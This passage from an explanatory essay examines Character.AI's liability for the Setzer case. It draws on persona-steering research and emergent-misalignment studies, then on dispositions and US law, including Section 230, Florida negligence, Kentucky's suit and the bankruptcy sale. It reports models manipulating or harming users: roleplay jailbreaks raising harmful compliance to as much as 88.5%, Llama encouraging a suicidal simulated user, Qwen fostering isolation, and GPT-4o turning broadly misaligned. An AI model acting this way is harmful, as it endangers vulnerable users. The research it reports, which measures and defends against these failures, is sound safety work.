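A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's group found directions for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up, and adding them caused the matching behaviour. The same directions shifted when a prompt, examples in the conversation or further training brought out the trait. So playing a nasty character on request and becoming nastier through training seem to use some of the same mechanisms.

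Lu and colleagues mapped whole characters this way in Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and engineer to bard and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each. Each model answered 240 questions under each instruction, for a total of 1,200 replies per role. The researchers used a separate model to remove replies that didn't play the part. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most.

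In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical characters at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other, with the default persona near the consultant end. The Assistant Axis is defined more directly, as the model's average activations when it answers as itself minus its average activations across the roles. Pushing a model away from the Assistant end changed who it claimed to be. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After a push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

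The axis also affected safety. When asked a set of dangerous questions alone, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of them. When the prompt first told them to play someone likely to comply, that rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. Pushing the models back towards the Assistant end of the axis lowered the rate significantly, and they often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

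In another test, the researchers started chats with 2,750 combinations of role and opening question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further a model had moved from the Assistant, its default persona, in its opening reply, the more often it complied, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon was more harmful. Leaving the default persona allows bad behaviour, and the particular character affects whether it occurs.

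### Drift in emotional conversations

The most relevant results for Character.AI come from chats where nobody asked the model to play a character. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant persona while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed their emotional troubles as if in therapy or pressed the models about their own consciousness. This happened in all three models, whichever system played the user.

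In one conversation, Llama told an increasingly attached user that it had never interacted with anyone like them before. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama encouraged the idea. In another conversation, Qwen told an isolated user "I will be with you forever" and didn't suggest talking to anyone else. These are single examples chosen to illustrate the problem, and the users were simulated. Still, two general-purpose models became possessive companions without a character card, so a jealous line from a character doesn't prove that jealousy was written into its card.

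The measurements only partly support the slow slide that "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The models mostly responded to what the user had just written, and those messages grew more emotional as the chats went on.

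Plain questions could therefore bring the default persona back. Qwen, playing a broker of inside information, gave unethical answers at first, then returned to the Assistant's range after several requests for ordinary explanations. When the user next asked for help with a fake passport, it refused in half the reruns. Setzer's messages to Daenerys contained few plain questions of this kind.

Lu and colleagues also built a safeguard that acts only when a model strays too far. It sets a minimum, τ, for the model's position on the axis:

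new h = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position, found by multiplying the matching numbers in h and v and adding the results. In a toy model with two activations, an axis of (1, 0) and a minimum of 4, a reply with activations (2, 3) has position 2. That is 2 below the minimum, so the formula moves the reply to (4, 3). A reply at (6, 3) has position 6, so it stays as it is.

Applying this at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to the jailbreak prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers also replayed the emotional conversations with the same user messages. Llama's replies now suggested that the user seek out other people, and treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. The user's messages therefore can't fully explain the original replies.

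### A villain among two million features

OpenAI researchers started with misbehaviour and traced it back to a character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance, and the model then behaved badly in general. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

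To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features, each with its own direction. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then strengthened these one at a time in the original model to see which caused bad behaviour, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

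The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the models trained on wrong answers behave better. It was also active when users tried to jailbreak a model by giving it a character to play. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its first training on general text, and that training on wrong answers made it rely more on a character who would give them.

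Two studies support the idea that the villain persona was already in the model before harmful training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned replies up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that matched these features, they found stories about villains and domination. The harmful training had also weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant, which is how persona capture appears inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant part of a model's activity before any harmful training, which makes it a better candidate for a cause.

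None of these researchers tested Character.AI's model, and all the methods need access to a model's internal activity. The results show that general-purpose models store characters in a form that affects what the models write. Character.AI's model probably does too, since it also learned from a great deal of text, but nobody outside the company can say how far its internal activity moves from its usual state when it plays a possessive lover.

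### A model with little to capture

Persona capture can only happen to a model that has a default persona to displace. Lu and colleagues tested models whose developers had trained them extensively to be helpful assistants. Character.AI trained its model to play any character, and the model that played Daenerys may never have had much of a default. If so, no character captured it, because it was switching between characters without an assistant persona that could interrupt them.

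The distinction affects how responsible the company looks. "Capture" makes the harm sound like an accident that happened to a well-behaved model. If the default was weak from the beginning, the company built it that way, and neither a card author nor a 14-year-old had to overcome anything.

A strong default persona can influence what a model writes even when it is writing as someone else. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant that the model would get a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a request to help with a mass poisoning. When asked only to finish the user's sentence, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The version without assistant training usually split about evenly across such tests. The Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote as the user, and they might also restrain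 what it writes as a jealous princess.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also tested a version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request, with no safety training. It did not misbehave broadly, but it did on 7% of the test, partly because it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. Further training on harmless text written by people made this failure more common. The model gave this answer without a character card describing a villain, though it still had an assistant's manner and so isn't a close match for a roleplay model. Ordinary roleplay training lowered refusal rates in tests by Zhao and colleagues, so a company that trains for roleplay should expect weaker limits unless it takes steps to keep them.

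There is little evidence about whether Character.AI's model was cautious by default. The system gave Setzer sound crisis advice in September 2023, which could reflect such a default. But the advice came from a therapist character, and a therapist in a story would give it too. The company's sample prompts can't settle the question either, because a company can train caution into a model without mentioning it in the prompt.

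Someone with the old model could easily settle much of this by running it with an empty card and sending it the kind of messages Setzer sent. If it answered like a careful assistant, the Daenerys card and the romance had displaced that disposition. If it made up a name and a past and carried on the story, there was little for them to displace. Even a base model leans towards some characters more than others. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models towards the Assistant end of the axis, the models described themselves more often as therapists and consultants, so some of what makes up a helpful character is present before anyone trains one.

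### Glasses, wires and keys

The forum post *A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines personas as collections of correlated propensities. "Propensity" is close to what philosophers mean by a disposition, and they have spent decades arguing about where dispositions reside. The simplest account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives it, is this:

x is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if x would do M if C held.

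A glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it, even if nothing ever does. A chatbot's disposition is better understood as a certain chance of giving a particular reply, since the software draws each reply at random. Philosophers have found three ways that defining a disposition by what would happen can fail, and Character.AI's software has a counterpart to each.

C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live the moment anything touches it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it is dead until then. Philosophers call such a device a fink. A reverse fink kills a live wire just before contact. A chatbot service would have a reverse fink if it switched to a safer model whenever a user mentioned suicide. The original model would keep its tendency to respond less safely, but no test that mentioned suicide would reveal it.

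Mark Johnston's example was a fragile glass in protective packing. The packing keeps the glass from breaking when someone strikes it, but the glass is as fragile as before. Philosophers call the packing a mask. An output filter is a mask because it blocks a reply that the model has already written. The safeguard on the Assistant Axis is also a mask, because it interferes with the activity that leads to a reply but leaves the weights as they were.

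An object can also appear to have a disposition it lacks, which is called mimicry. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but if a man who hates styrofoam hears someone tap it and tears it to pieces, it has broken when struck for reasons that have little to do with its make-up. Character.AI's edit button can mimic a model's disposition in the same way, because it puts a user's words under the character's name. The company claims that Setzer rewrote the most graphic replies. If he did, those replies are not evidence about the model, but the unedited ones still are.

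A character card resembles the blow to the glass more than the fink that makes a dead wire live. The card enters the model as text and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is better described as supplying the condition in which an existing disposition shows than as giving the model a new one. The exception would be a character for which the site adjusted the model itself, as Lee and Joseph suggest users can do through light fine-tuning. If a card did give the model a new disposition, the company could say that its model was harmless until a user changed it.

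David Lewis tried to deal with finks by proposing, roughly, that a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that would cause the behaviour in the right condition, provided the thing kept that property for long enough. A live wire, for instance, has free electrons whatever device someone has attached to it. The features Wang and colleagues found could be part of such an inner cause. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model still scored zero for misbehaviour. They may therefore have detected part of a disposition before it appeared in the model's behaviour.

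The same disposition can have different internal causes in different models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules. Similarly, a search that found no toxic persona feature in Character.AI's model wouldn't show that the model lacks a disposition to harmful behavior.

Lewis also thought that all dispositions are intrinsic, so that two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same ones. Sydney Shoemaker's front-door key poses a problem for this view. If he changes the lock, the key no longer has the power to open his door, although the key itself is no different. One reply is that the key only ever had the power to open locks of a certain shape, and it still does. Jennifer McKitrick rejects this reply and argues that many dispositions, such as vulnerability,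 are extrinsic, meaning that they depend partly on a thing's surroundings. Seungbae Park's *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* defends the opposite view, using a simpler definition of a disposition as how one thing would interact with another. For Character.AI, it is enough that both sides agree that the key opens the door only while it fits the lock.

### Five places to put the disposition

If the tendency to answer a lonely user's affection with possessive demands resides in some part of the system, it should move with that part and remain when everything else is replaced.

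The disposition seems to reside in the character card, since changing the card changes the character, but a card needs a model to produce messages, and its effect on a reader depends on which model runs it. In the Singapore test, replacing "Best Friend" with "Bully Cheerleader" brought in insults that had been almost absent before. McKitrick could say that a card really is disposed to draw out jealousy, as a key is disposed to open a door. In this comparison the model is the lock, and it can change. Character.AI changed it by introducing its teen model, and *CompanionSafe* ran the same cards on ten models.

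The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are a better candidate for where the disposition resides. An exact copy on another company's computers would give the same spread of replies to the same prompts, as Lewis would expect of an intrinsic disposition. The ability to play villains and jealous lovers is also in the weights before anyone writes a character card.

The problem with attributing a disposition to the weights is that they have too many. The Llama model that encouraged a distressed user would comfort another, and almost any large model will write possessive lines if the prompt pushes hard enough. If nearly every model has a disposition, having it isn't grounds for condemning any one of them. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's work on dispositions suggests a solution. They stress that one thing can be more disposed to break than another. Enough force will break a steel bar,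 but nobody calls steel fragile. Similarly, a model that turns possessive on a two-line romantic card is more disposed to possessiveness than one that does so only after a page of explicit instructions. If we measure the disposition by degree, we can locate it in the weights and still distinguish a careless company from a careful one.

Perhaps the disposition belongs to the weights and the card together. Lewis discusses a similar case in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), where he imagines a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he encountered it. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two form a system with its own disposition. In simple cases, he thinks, it makes no difference which we say. "Daenerys is jealous" seems to describe such a system, since it isn't quite about a text file or about a network that also plays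 study partners. Attributing the disposition to the pair also helps explain harm that appears only when a risky card is combined with a risky model.

But looking at the pair of character and model doesn't reliably show what causes a behavior. If a thousand unrelated romantic characters all became possessive on the same weights, it would be odd to report a thousand separate dispositions and not mention the weights they shared. The pair can also change without anyone noticing, because users still see Daenerys with the same name and greeting after the company replaces the model.

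The disposition might reside in the running conversation, because so much of the behaviour appears late. In most of the longer *CompanionSafe* conversations that went wrong, the first reply was harmless, and Setzer had exchanged messages with Daenerys for months before the last one. Something in his chats had changed by February 2024, and that change was in the text. If he had opened a new chat with the same character, the model would have started without that text, apart from whatever his persona and any memory feature carried over. But a transcript, like a character card, doesn't determine the next reply by itself, because a different model, or the same Llama with the safeguard switched on, might respond to it quite differently.

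The remaining candidate is the whole platform, including its filter, length limit, memory and listings. It is the best place to locate the disposition that matters most to a parent, the tendency to send certain messages to a child. Two services could run the same model and expose children to very different risks. McKitrick's point about vulnerability applies here too. A town becomes less vulnerable when somebody builds a fortress around it, even if nothing inside the town has changed.

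Yet attributing the disposition to "the whole platform" can hide a fault, because the platform includes every card and every filter, and an engineer still wouldn't know what to repair. It can also make a masked problem look solved. Some philosophers would say that a packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Even on their view, the glass would break if someone unpacked it and struck it. Similarly, a buyer who took Character.AI's model out of the bankruptcy without the filter would get a model that produces everything the filter had been blocking.

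No candidate for where the disposition resides passes every swap, mainly because people use "the disposition" to mean several different things. The tendency to turn romance into possessiveness belongs to the model's weights and can be stronger or weaker. The jealousy of a particular Daenerys belongs to those weights combined with her character card. The tendency to write "please do" on Setzer's last evening belonged to the weights combined with everything in the prompt at that point, and the tendency to let that reply reach him belonged to the platform.

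### "It was only the character"

A model that was possessive only in character still has a disposition to be possessive when playing such a character. Every disposition needs some condition to bring it out, just as a fragile glass breaks only when something strikes it. On a site full of romantic characters, the model is in that condition all the time.

A model's lines as Daenerys don't prove that it would be possessive as a maths tutor, just as playing a murderer every night doesn't show that an actor is disposed to kill. The company's defenders could fairly make this comparison, but the actor's victim is only pretending to be hurt. Sewell Setzer was a real boy, and being asked to give up other relationships could affect him even if the request came from a fictional character. An actor can also stop the scene if somebody is hurt. If a model can't, that inability is one of its own dispositions,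 and playing a part doesn't excuse it.

Locating the disposition does not settle who is to blame. That depends on who knew about the tendency, who could have weakened it, and what each of them owed to the person reading the replies. If a bare live wire in a hallway shocks someone, the blame goes to the electrician who left it there, or to the landlord who had heard about it and did nothing. Similarly, a card author who sets out to make a model torment people shares the blame, even if the capacity for torment was already in the weights. And even if the disposition resided entirely in the cards, the company would still have chosen to run them on its own model for anyone who entered a birth date.

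## Who counts as author and who had control in law

A court can hold a company responsible for a chatbot's reply without deciding where the disposition behind it resides. The narrower questions in US law are whether the company helped create the words or only carried words that somebody else supplied, and whether it could have foreseen the danger and reduced it. A company that only carried the words may still have had a duty to reduce the danger, just as a swimming pool owner has to mark the shallow end even if the dares come from teenagers.

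### Section 230, the card and the reply

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If someone posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue that person but usually not the forum. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A single sentence can therefore have several providers, and a website that is one of them has no immunity for it.

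If "in part" were read loosely, little of the immunity would remain, since every website does something to what its users post. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set a limit on that phrase in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site matched people who wanted to share housing. It required subscribers to choose from set answers about their sex, sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and used those answers to decide who saw which listings. It also offered a blank box for comments.

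The judges held that a site loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had no immunity for its compulsory questions and matching, but it did for whatever people chose to write in the blank box. The site still won the case four years later, when the same court decided that fair housing law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate.

A character card is mostly a form that its author fills in, so if a user writes a greeting that libels a real person, the company has a good claim to immunity under Section 230 for displaying it. That claim fails for default characters, because the company wrote their cards. It is less clear whether the company is immune when it promotes a user's card. Courts have usually treated recommending other people's content as protected, but in 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that TikTok's recommendations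 were its own expression and fell outside Section 230.

A generated reply is much harder to treat like text that a user types into a blank box. Suppose the card for the Daenerys character, which asked Setzer to turn away other women, described her as jealous. The card's author would have supplied the jealousy, but the model turned it into a demand on a particular boy. If the wrong lies in making that demand of a 14-year-old, the company's model contributed the wrongful part. The Ninth Circuit gave a similar example. A site that corrects the spelling in a user's message stays immune, but one that deletes the "not" from "he did not steal the artwork" becomes responsible for the libel.

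The company's best defense is that its model is a neutral tool. The Ninth Circuit said that an ordinary search engine adds nothing unlawful when someone searches for a "white roommate", and a user who creates a bully and gets insults has likewise received what they asked for. But the model writes new sentences, whereas a search engine finds pages that other people wrote. The defense is stronger when a reply only repeats sample dialogue from the character card, and strongest when the chatting user typed the line with the edit button. If Setzer did rewrite some replies, Section 230 would probably protect the company for his additions, but not for what the model wrote before them.

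A company can lose its Section 230 immunity even if it is responsible for only a small part of an unlawful statement, as long as that part contributes to what makes the statement unlawful. The statute doesn't require anyone to divide responsibility into percentages.

The Kentucky Attorney General argues in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* (2026) that the chats are the company's own content, and cites a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* article which concludes that Section 230 likely doesn't protect generated text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, though his remark was not a ruling.

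### Why the company argued for listeners' rights

Section 230 was not among the defences that Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered in Garcia's case. She ruled only on the motions before her, so the company could still have raised it later. At that stage the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, particularly users' right to receive speech.

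*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, gives a plausible explanation for why the defendants relied on listeners' rights. Goldman, a law professor who is sceptical of such suits, thinks this let them avoid saying whether they published the replies, so they could still deny being publishers if somebody sued them for libel. He compares the argument to the passive voice, in which content gets created and nobody has to say who created it. He was going by the judge's account of the defence and had not checked the briefs.

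By basing its First Amendment defense on listeners' rights, the company also avoided having to say whose expression the replies were. If it had called them its own, it would have come close to admitting that it created them, which would undermine any later claim under Section 230. If it had called them the users' content, it would have had to explain which user wrote the line about other women.

But Goldman thinks the defendants gave up some of their strongest free-speech arguments by not claiming to be speakers. Relying on listeners' rights was also awkward in this case, because the listener was a boy who had allegedly become addicted to what he was receiving.

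### Whether the replies are speech

Conway's order of May 2025 repeats Garcia's allegation that custom characters rely primarily on the company's programming. Conway had not tested this allegation, and she did not find that the company wrote Daenerys. None of her rulings depends on the allegation. She addressed speech, defects and duty without considering how much of a character came from its card.

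She agreed that the company could defend its users' speech rights. The Supreme Court had let a beer seller argue on behalf of young men whom the law stopped from buying its beer, and she thought Character.AI was in a similar position. But those rights cover only speech, and she was not persuaded that the characters' replies were speech. The defendants had compared the replies to video game characters and social media posts without explaining how they were alike.

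Conway relied on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). If people write software to remove posts that support some opinion, the software carries out their choice. If they ask an AI to remove whatever is "hateful" and the AI determines what counts as hateful, perhaps no human has chosen to exclude any particular message. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, which left the question open.

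FIRE, a free-speech group, asked for an immediate appeal, arguing that putting words together to convey a message is the essence of speech. It warned that if AI output has no protection, governments could control much of what people say with these tools and learn from them. It also pointed out that early rulings on a new technology can last for decades, as one did for Section 230. On his blog, Eric Goldman calls Conway's doubt about whether strings of words are speech plainly wrong. He says a court could reasonably ask who the speaker is, but not whether there is speech. He also complains that Conway ignored an Illinois ruling that rejected addiction claims against the game platform Roblox, partly on free-speech grounds.

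The critics have found a weakness in the order, because if the right belongs to the listener, it is not obvious why a human must have chosen each word. Someone can learn about a tax law by asking a chatbot, and a government that banned chatbots from criticising the law would limit what that person could learn. Conway's defenders can respond that the cases she relied on protect ideas that people communicate, and that the company's lawyers had to show how the chatbot's replies communicated such ideas.

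Calling the replies speech would not have ended Garcia's case, because the law already holds people liable for some kinds of speech, including fraud and libel. An adult who sent sexual messages to a 14-year-old could not defeat every claim by arguing that the messages were speech. FIRE's warning is strongest against a rule that AI output is never protected, and Conway did not adopt such a rule.

The parties settled before an appeals court considered the First Amendment question, which has since come up in a case against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. A ruling in her case could settle more than the Character.AI cases did, because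 ChatGPT is a general assistant and no outside author wrote a character card for it.

### Defects in the app and ideas inside it

Product liability law makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the seller was careless. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. In one case that Conway cites, a mother said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court rejected her claim because the harm came from what the game expressed. In another, a man hit by a Lyft driver said the company's app had distracted the driver, and a Florida court let him treat the app as a product because his complaint was about its design.

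Conway divided Garcia's complaints along the same line. Some were about content, namely sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about the app itself, which did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway ruled that the app counts as a product for claims that arise from defects in the app rather than from its content. In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

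Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical. He argues that designing an app is a form of expression, and that nobody can describe a defect in a chatbot without describing what the chatbot says. He also argues that the lack of an age check cannot be a defect, because the First Amendment forbids governments to make websites check ages.

The last objection is now much weaker. In June 2025, a month after the order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. That ruling concerned a narrower kind of site, but it shows that the Constitution allows some compulsory age checks.

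The other two objections are harder to answer, though the line is clear in easy cases. One way to draw it is to ask whether the company could fix the fault without deciding which ideas a character may express. It could add an age check or a report button, or remove the moving dots that make a character seem to be typing, and still leave every sentence available to adults. But to stop a character from asking a boy to be faithful, it would have to restrict what the character says. The model's tendency towards possessive romance falls between the two, because engineers would change the product to reduce it, but they would do so to get rid of certain messages.

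Conway's claim about causation also needed proof. Setzer was 14, and the app was then rated 12 and over, so even a perfect age check would have let him in. The check could have helped only if the company had treated 14-year-olds differently, but at the time it gave every age group the same experience.

### A risk the company could control

Garcia also sued for negligence, which required her to show that the company owed her son a duty of care. Florida law does not usually make anyone liable for another person's suicide, except those who take custody of the person, such as hospitals. Garcia accepted that the company never had custody of Setzer, but her lawyers argued that its control over the chatbot was enough. Conway noted that they had cited no legal authority for this.

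Conway found a duty on a different ground. In Florida, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take care to reduce it if they are in a position to control it. Garcia had alleged at length that the defendants knew the dangers of such a model. Conway wrote that by releasing it to the public, they created a foreseeable risk that they were able to control.

This reasoning applies even if a stranger wrote every word of the Daenerys card, because the company still decided which model used it and who could open it. A card's author might also owe a duty if they could foresee the harm, but they had far less power to prevent it because they could not see or stop the conversation. Garcia would still have had to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused her son's death.

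Suppliers of a model could also be responsible because of their control over it. Conway let Garcia proceed with claims against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the service could not have run without Google's specialised computing. Horwitz reports that Google told Reuters it had played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Goldman worries that this theory could make any company that licenses a model to others liable for whatever the licensees build with it.

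Conway dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was directed at Setzer and not at his mother. In one of the surviving claims, Garcia sought the return of what the company had gained from her son's subscription fees and data, and she disowned any contract he had entered into as a minor. The law often lets minors withdraw from contracts, so a clause in the company's terms of service that makes users the owners of generated replies is an especially weak defence against a child.

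### A settlement without an answer

Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, and no jury considered who was responsible for the replies. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of court dockets and attorneys general's websites, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October. The settled Character.AI cases had ended in dismissals that month.

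A settlement is poor evidence for or against a company's authorship. The company may pay because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and make its chat logs public. Conway's order still stands, but a trial judge's ruling at this stage does not bind other courts, and she assumed facts that a trial would have tested.

### Kentucky's claims

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first over chatbot harm brought by a state. The state's lawyers call the service defective throughout the complaint, but none of their five claims is for product liability. The first claim is that the company deceived consumers about safety. The others concern its use of children's data, two sets of privacy protections, and the profits it made. The state wants court orders against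 the practices, the return of the profits and up to $2,000 for each wilful violation.

This largely avoids the question of who wrote the characters. If the company told parents that the service was safe and well moderated while knowing otherwise, the false statement was its own, even if users had written every harmful reply. The data claims don't depend on authorship either. Kentucky's claim that its case involves no third-party speech at all is more open to dispute, because the state also complains about particular characters that users created.

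A Kentucky court has rejected similar defences from TikTok. According to State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*, the Scott County Circuit Court turned down the company's arguments under Section 230 and the First Amendment and let the state's suit over addictive features proceed. The Character.AI case is in a different county, and its judge need not agree. But a Section 230 defence looks even weaker for Character.AI, because its own model wrote the text, while TikTok mostly shows videos that other people made.

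Kentucky's case was still pending when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, five days after the state filed its unredacted complaint. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, with an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public. Kentucky can probably continue its case, but it would have to collect any money alongside the other creditors. The pause doesn't automatically cover the two founders, whom Kentucky also sued.

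### Laws that bind whoever runs the chatbot

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to the "operator", defined as whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. Because the definition doesn't mention who wrote the character, Character.AI is an operator even when a user wrote it, and a user doesn't become an operator by filling in a character card on someone else's site.

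Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable steps against certain sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. New York had brought in a narrower law with similar duties in November 2025.

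California's SB 243 exempts video game chatbots only if their replies are limited to the game and they cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. The company's comparison between Daenerys and a game character would therefore not help it there, because the Daenerys chatbot could discuss almost anything.

Another California law, AB 316, took effect on the same day. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company that says neither it nor the user wrote a reply therefore cannot use the AI's autonomy as a defence. Other defences remain available, including evidence that somebody else shared the fault, so Character.AI could still argue that a card's author or the user chatting with the character was partly at fault.

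None of these laws existed when Setzer died, and it is hard to know how much they would have changed. He told the Daenerys character outright that he sometimes thought about killing himself, and SB 243 would have called for a referral at that point. In his last messages, he wrote only of coming home. An operator's protocol could recognise plain statements and comply with much of the law, yet still miss coded messages like these.

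### The end of open-ended chat for teenagers

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 from 24 November. The change applied to every character on the site, including kind ones. The people who had written the characters did not have to edit anything and had no say in the decision. If control means being able to change who is exposed to a risk, the company had it and the characters' authors did not.

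Character.AI's control was incomplete. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that children could still get in by entering a false birth date, and that a new feature called Stories let under-18s set up romantic and violent scenes between characters. No website can stop every determined 15-year-old, but Conway's test requires only reasonable care from someone in a position to reduce the danger.

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a later safety measure to prove that a defendant was negligent or that its product was defective, so the change can't be treated as an admission that the company should have made it in 2023. The rule does allow such a measure as evidence that the defendant had control, or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes those points.

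One reason is that companies would hesitate to fix anything if each repair could be used against them. Another is that a repair is weak evidence of earlier fault, because the company may be acting on knowledge it didn't have before. An English judge, Baron Bramwell, mocked the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". By October 2025 Character.AI had faced several lawsuits and heavy press coverage, and California's governor had signed SB 243 sixteen days before the announcement. The company might have restricted teenagers because it thought they were in danger, because it feared the next lawsuit, or for both reasons.

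To show earlier fault, Garcia needed evidence from before February 2024 of what the founders knew, what warnings had reached the company, and what it could have done. The last is the easiest to show, because the site already asked for a birth date and could have closed open-ended chat to anyone who gave an age under 18, even if it couldn't reliably catch those who lied.

### The bankruptcy and the sale of the models

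Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company reorganise or sell itself under court supervision, on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the service down if no suitable buyer appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blames high costs, along with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company also had a costly product and too little income, and might have failed without them.

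Disney made the opening bid and has now won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology, along with some of the company's legal claims against others, for $20 million. A year before the bid, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters from its site, complaining that the chatbots could be sexually exploitative and dangerous to children.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the main business. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bid covers the brand, the website, the apps and the AI models, and is a little over 1% of the $2.7 billion that Garcia's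 complaint gave for the 2024 Google deal. Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories will move with the platform. A user who owns a character under the terms of service can take the text of its card elsewhere, but the model that generates the character's replies belongs to whoever buys it.

The company explains in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. After such a sale, people with claims against the old company generally have to seek payment from the proceeds rather than from the buyer. That would make it harder for families to sue Smirks and Pangs over past chats. It would not excuse the new owner for harm that its own service causes after the sale, even if the model and the cards are the same.

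The 40 attorneys general who intervened in the case are worried about what happens after the sale. The Illinois Attorney General explains that the limits on minors are voluntary and a buyer could reverse them. Kentucky has asked for an order that would also bind the company's successors, but does not have one. SB 243 applies to any operator, but it would not stop a new owner from reopening open-ended chat to teenagers.

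The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. This protects children's privacy, but it could also separate the logs and models needed to replay Setzer's chats. If the company recorded him as a minor, his logs would stay with the bankrupt company while its models went to Smirks and Pangs, and an investigator would need access from both.

The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. The company expects to complete the sales around 31 December. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs is not completed, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform.
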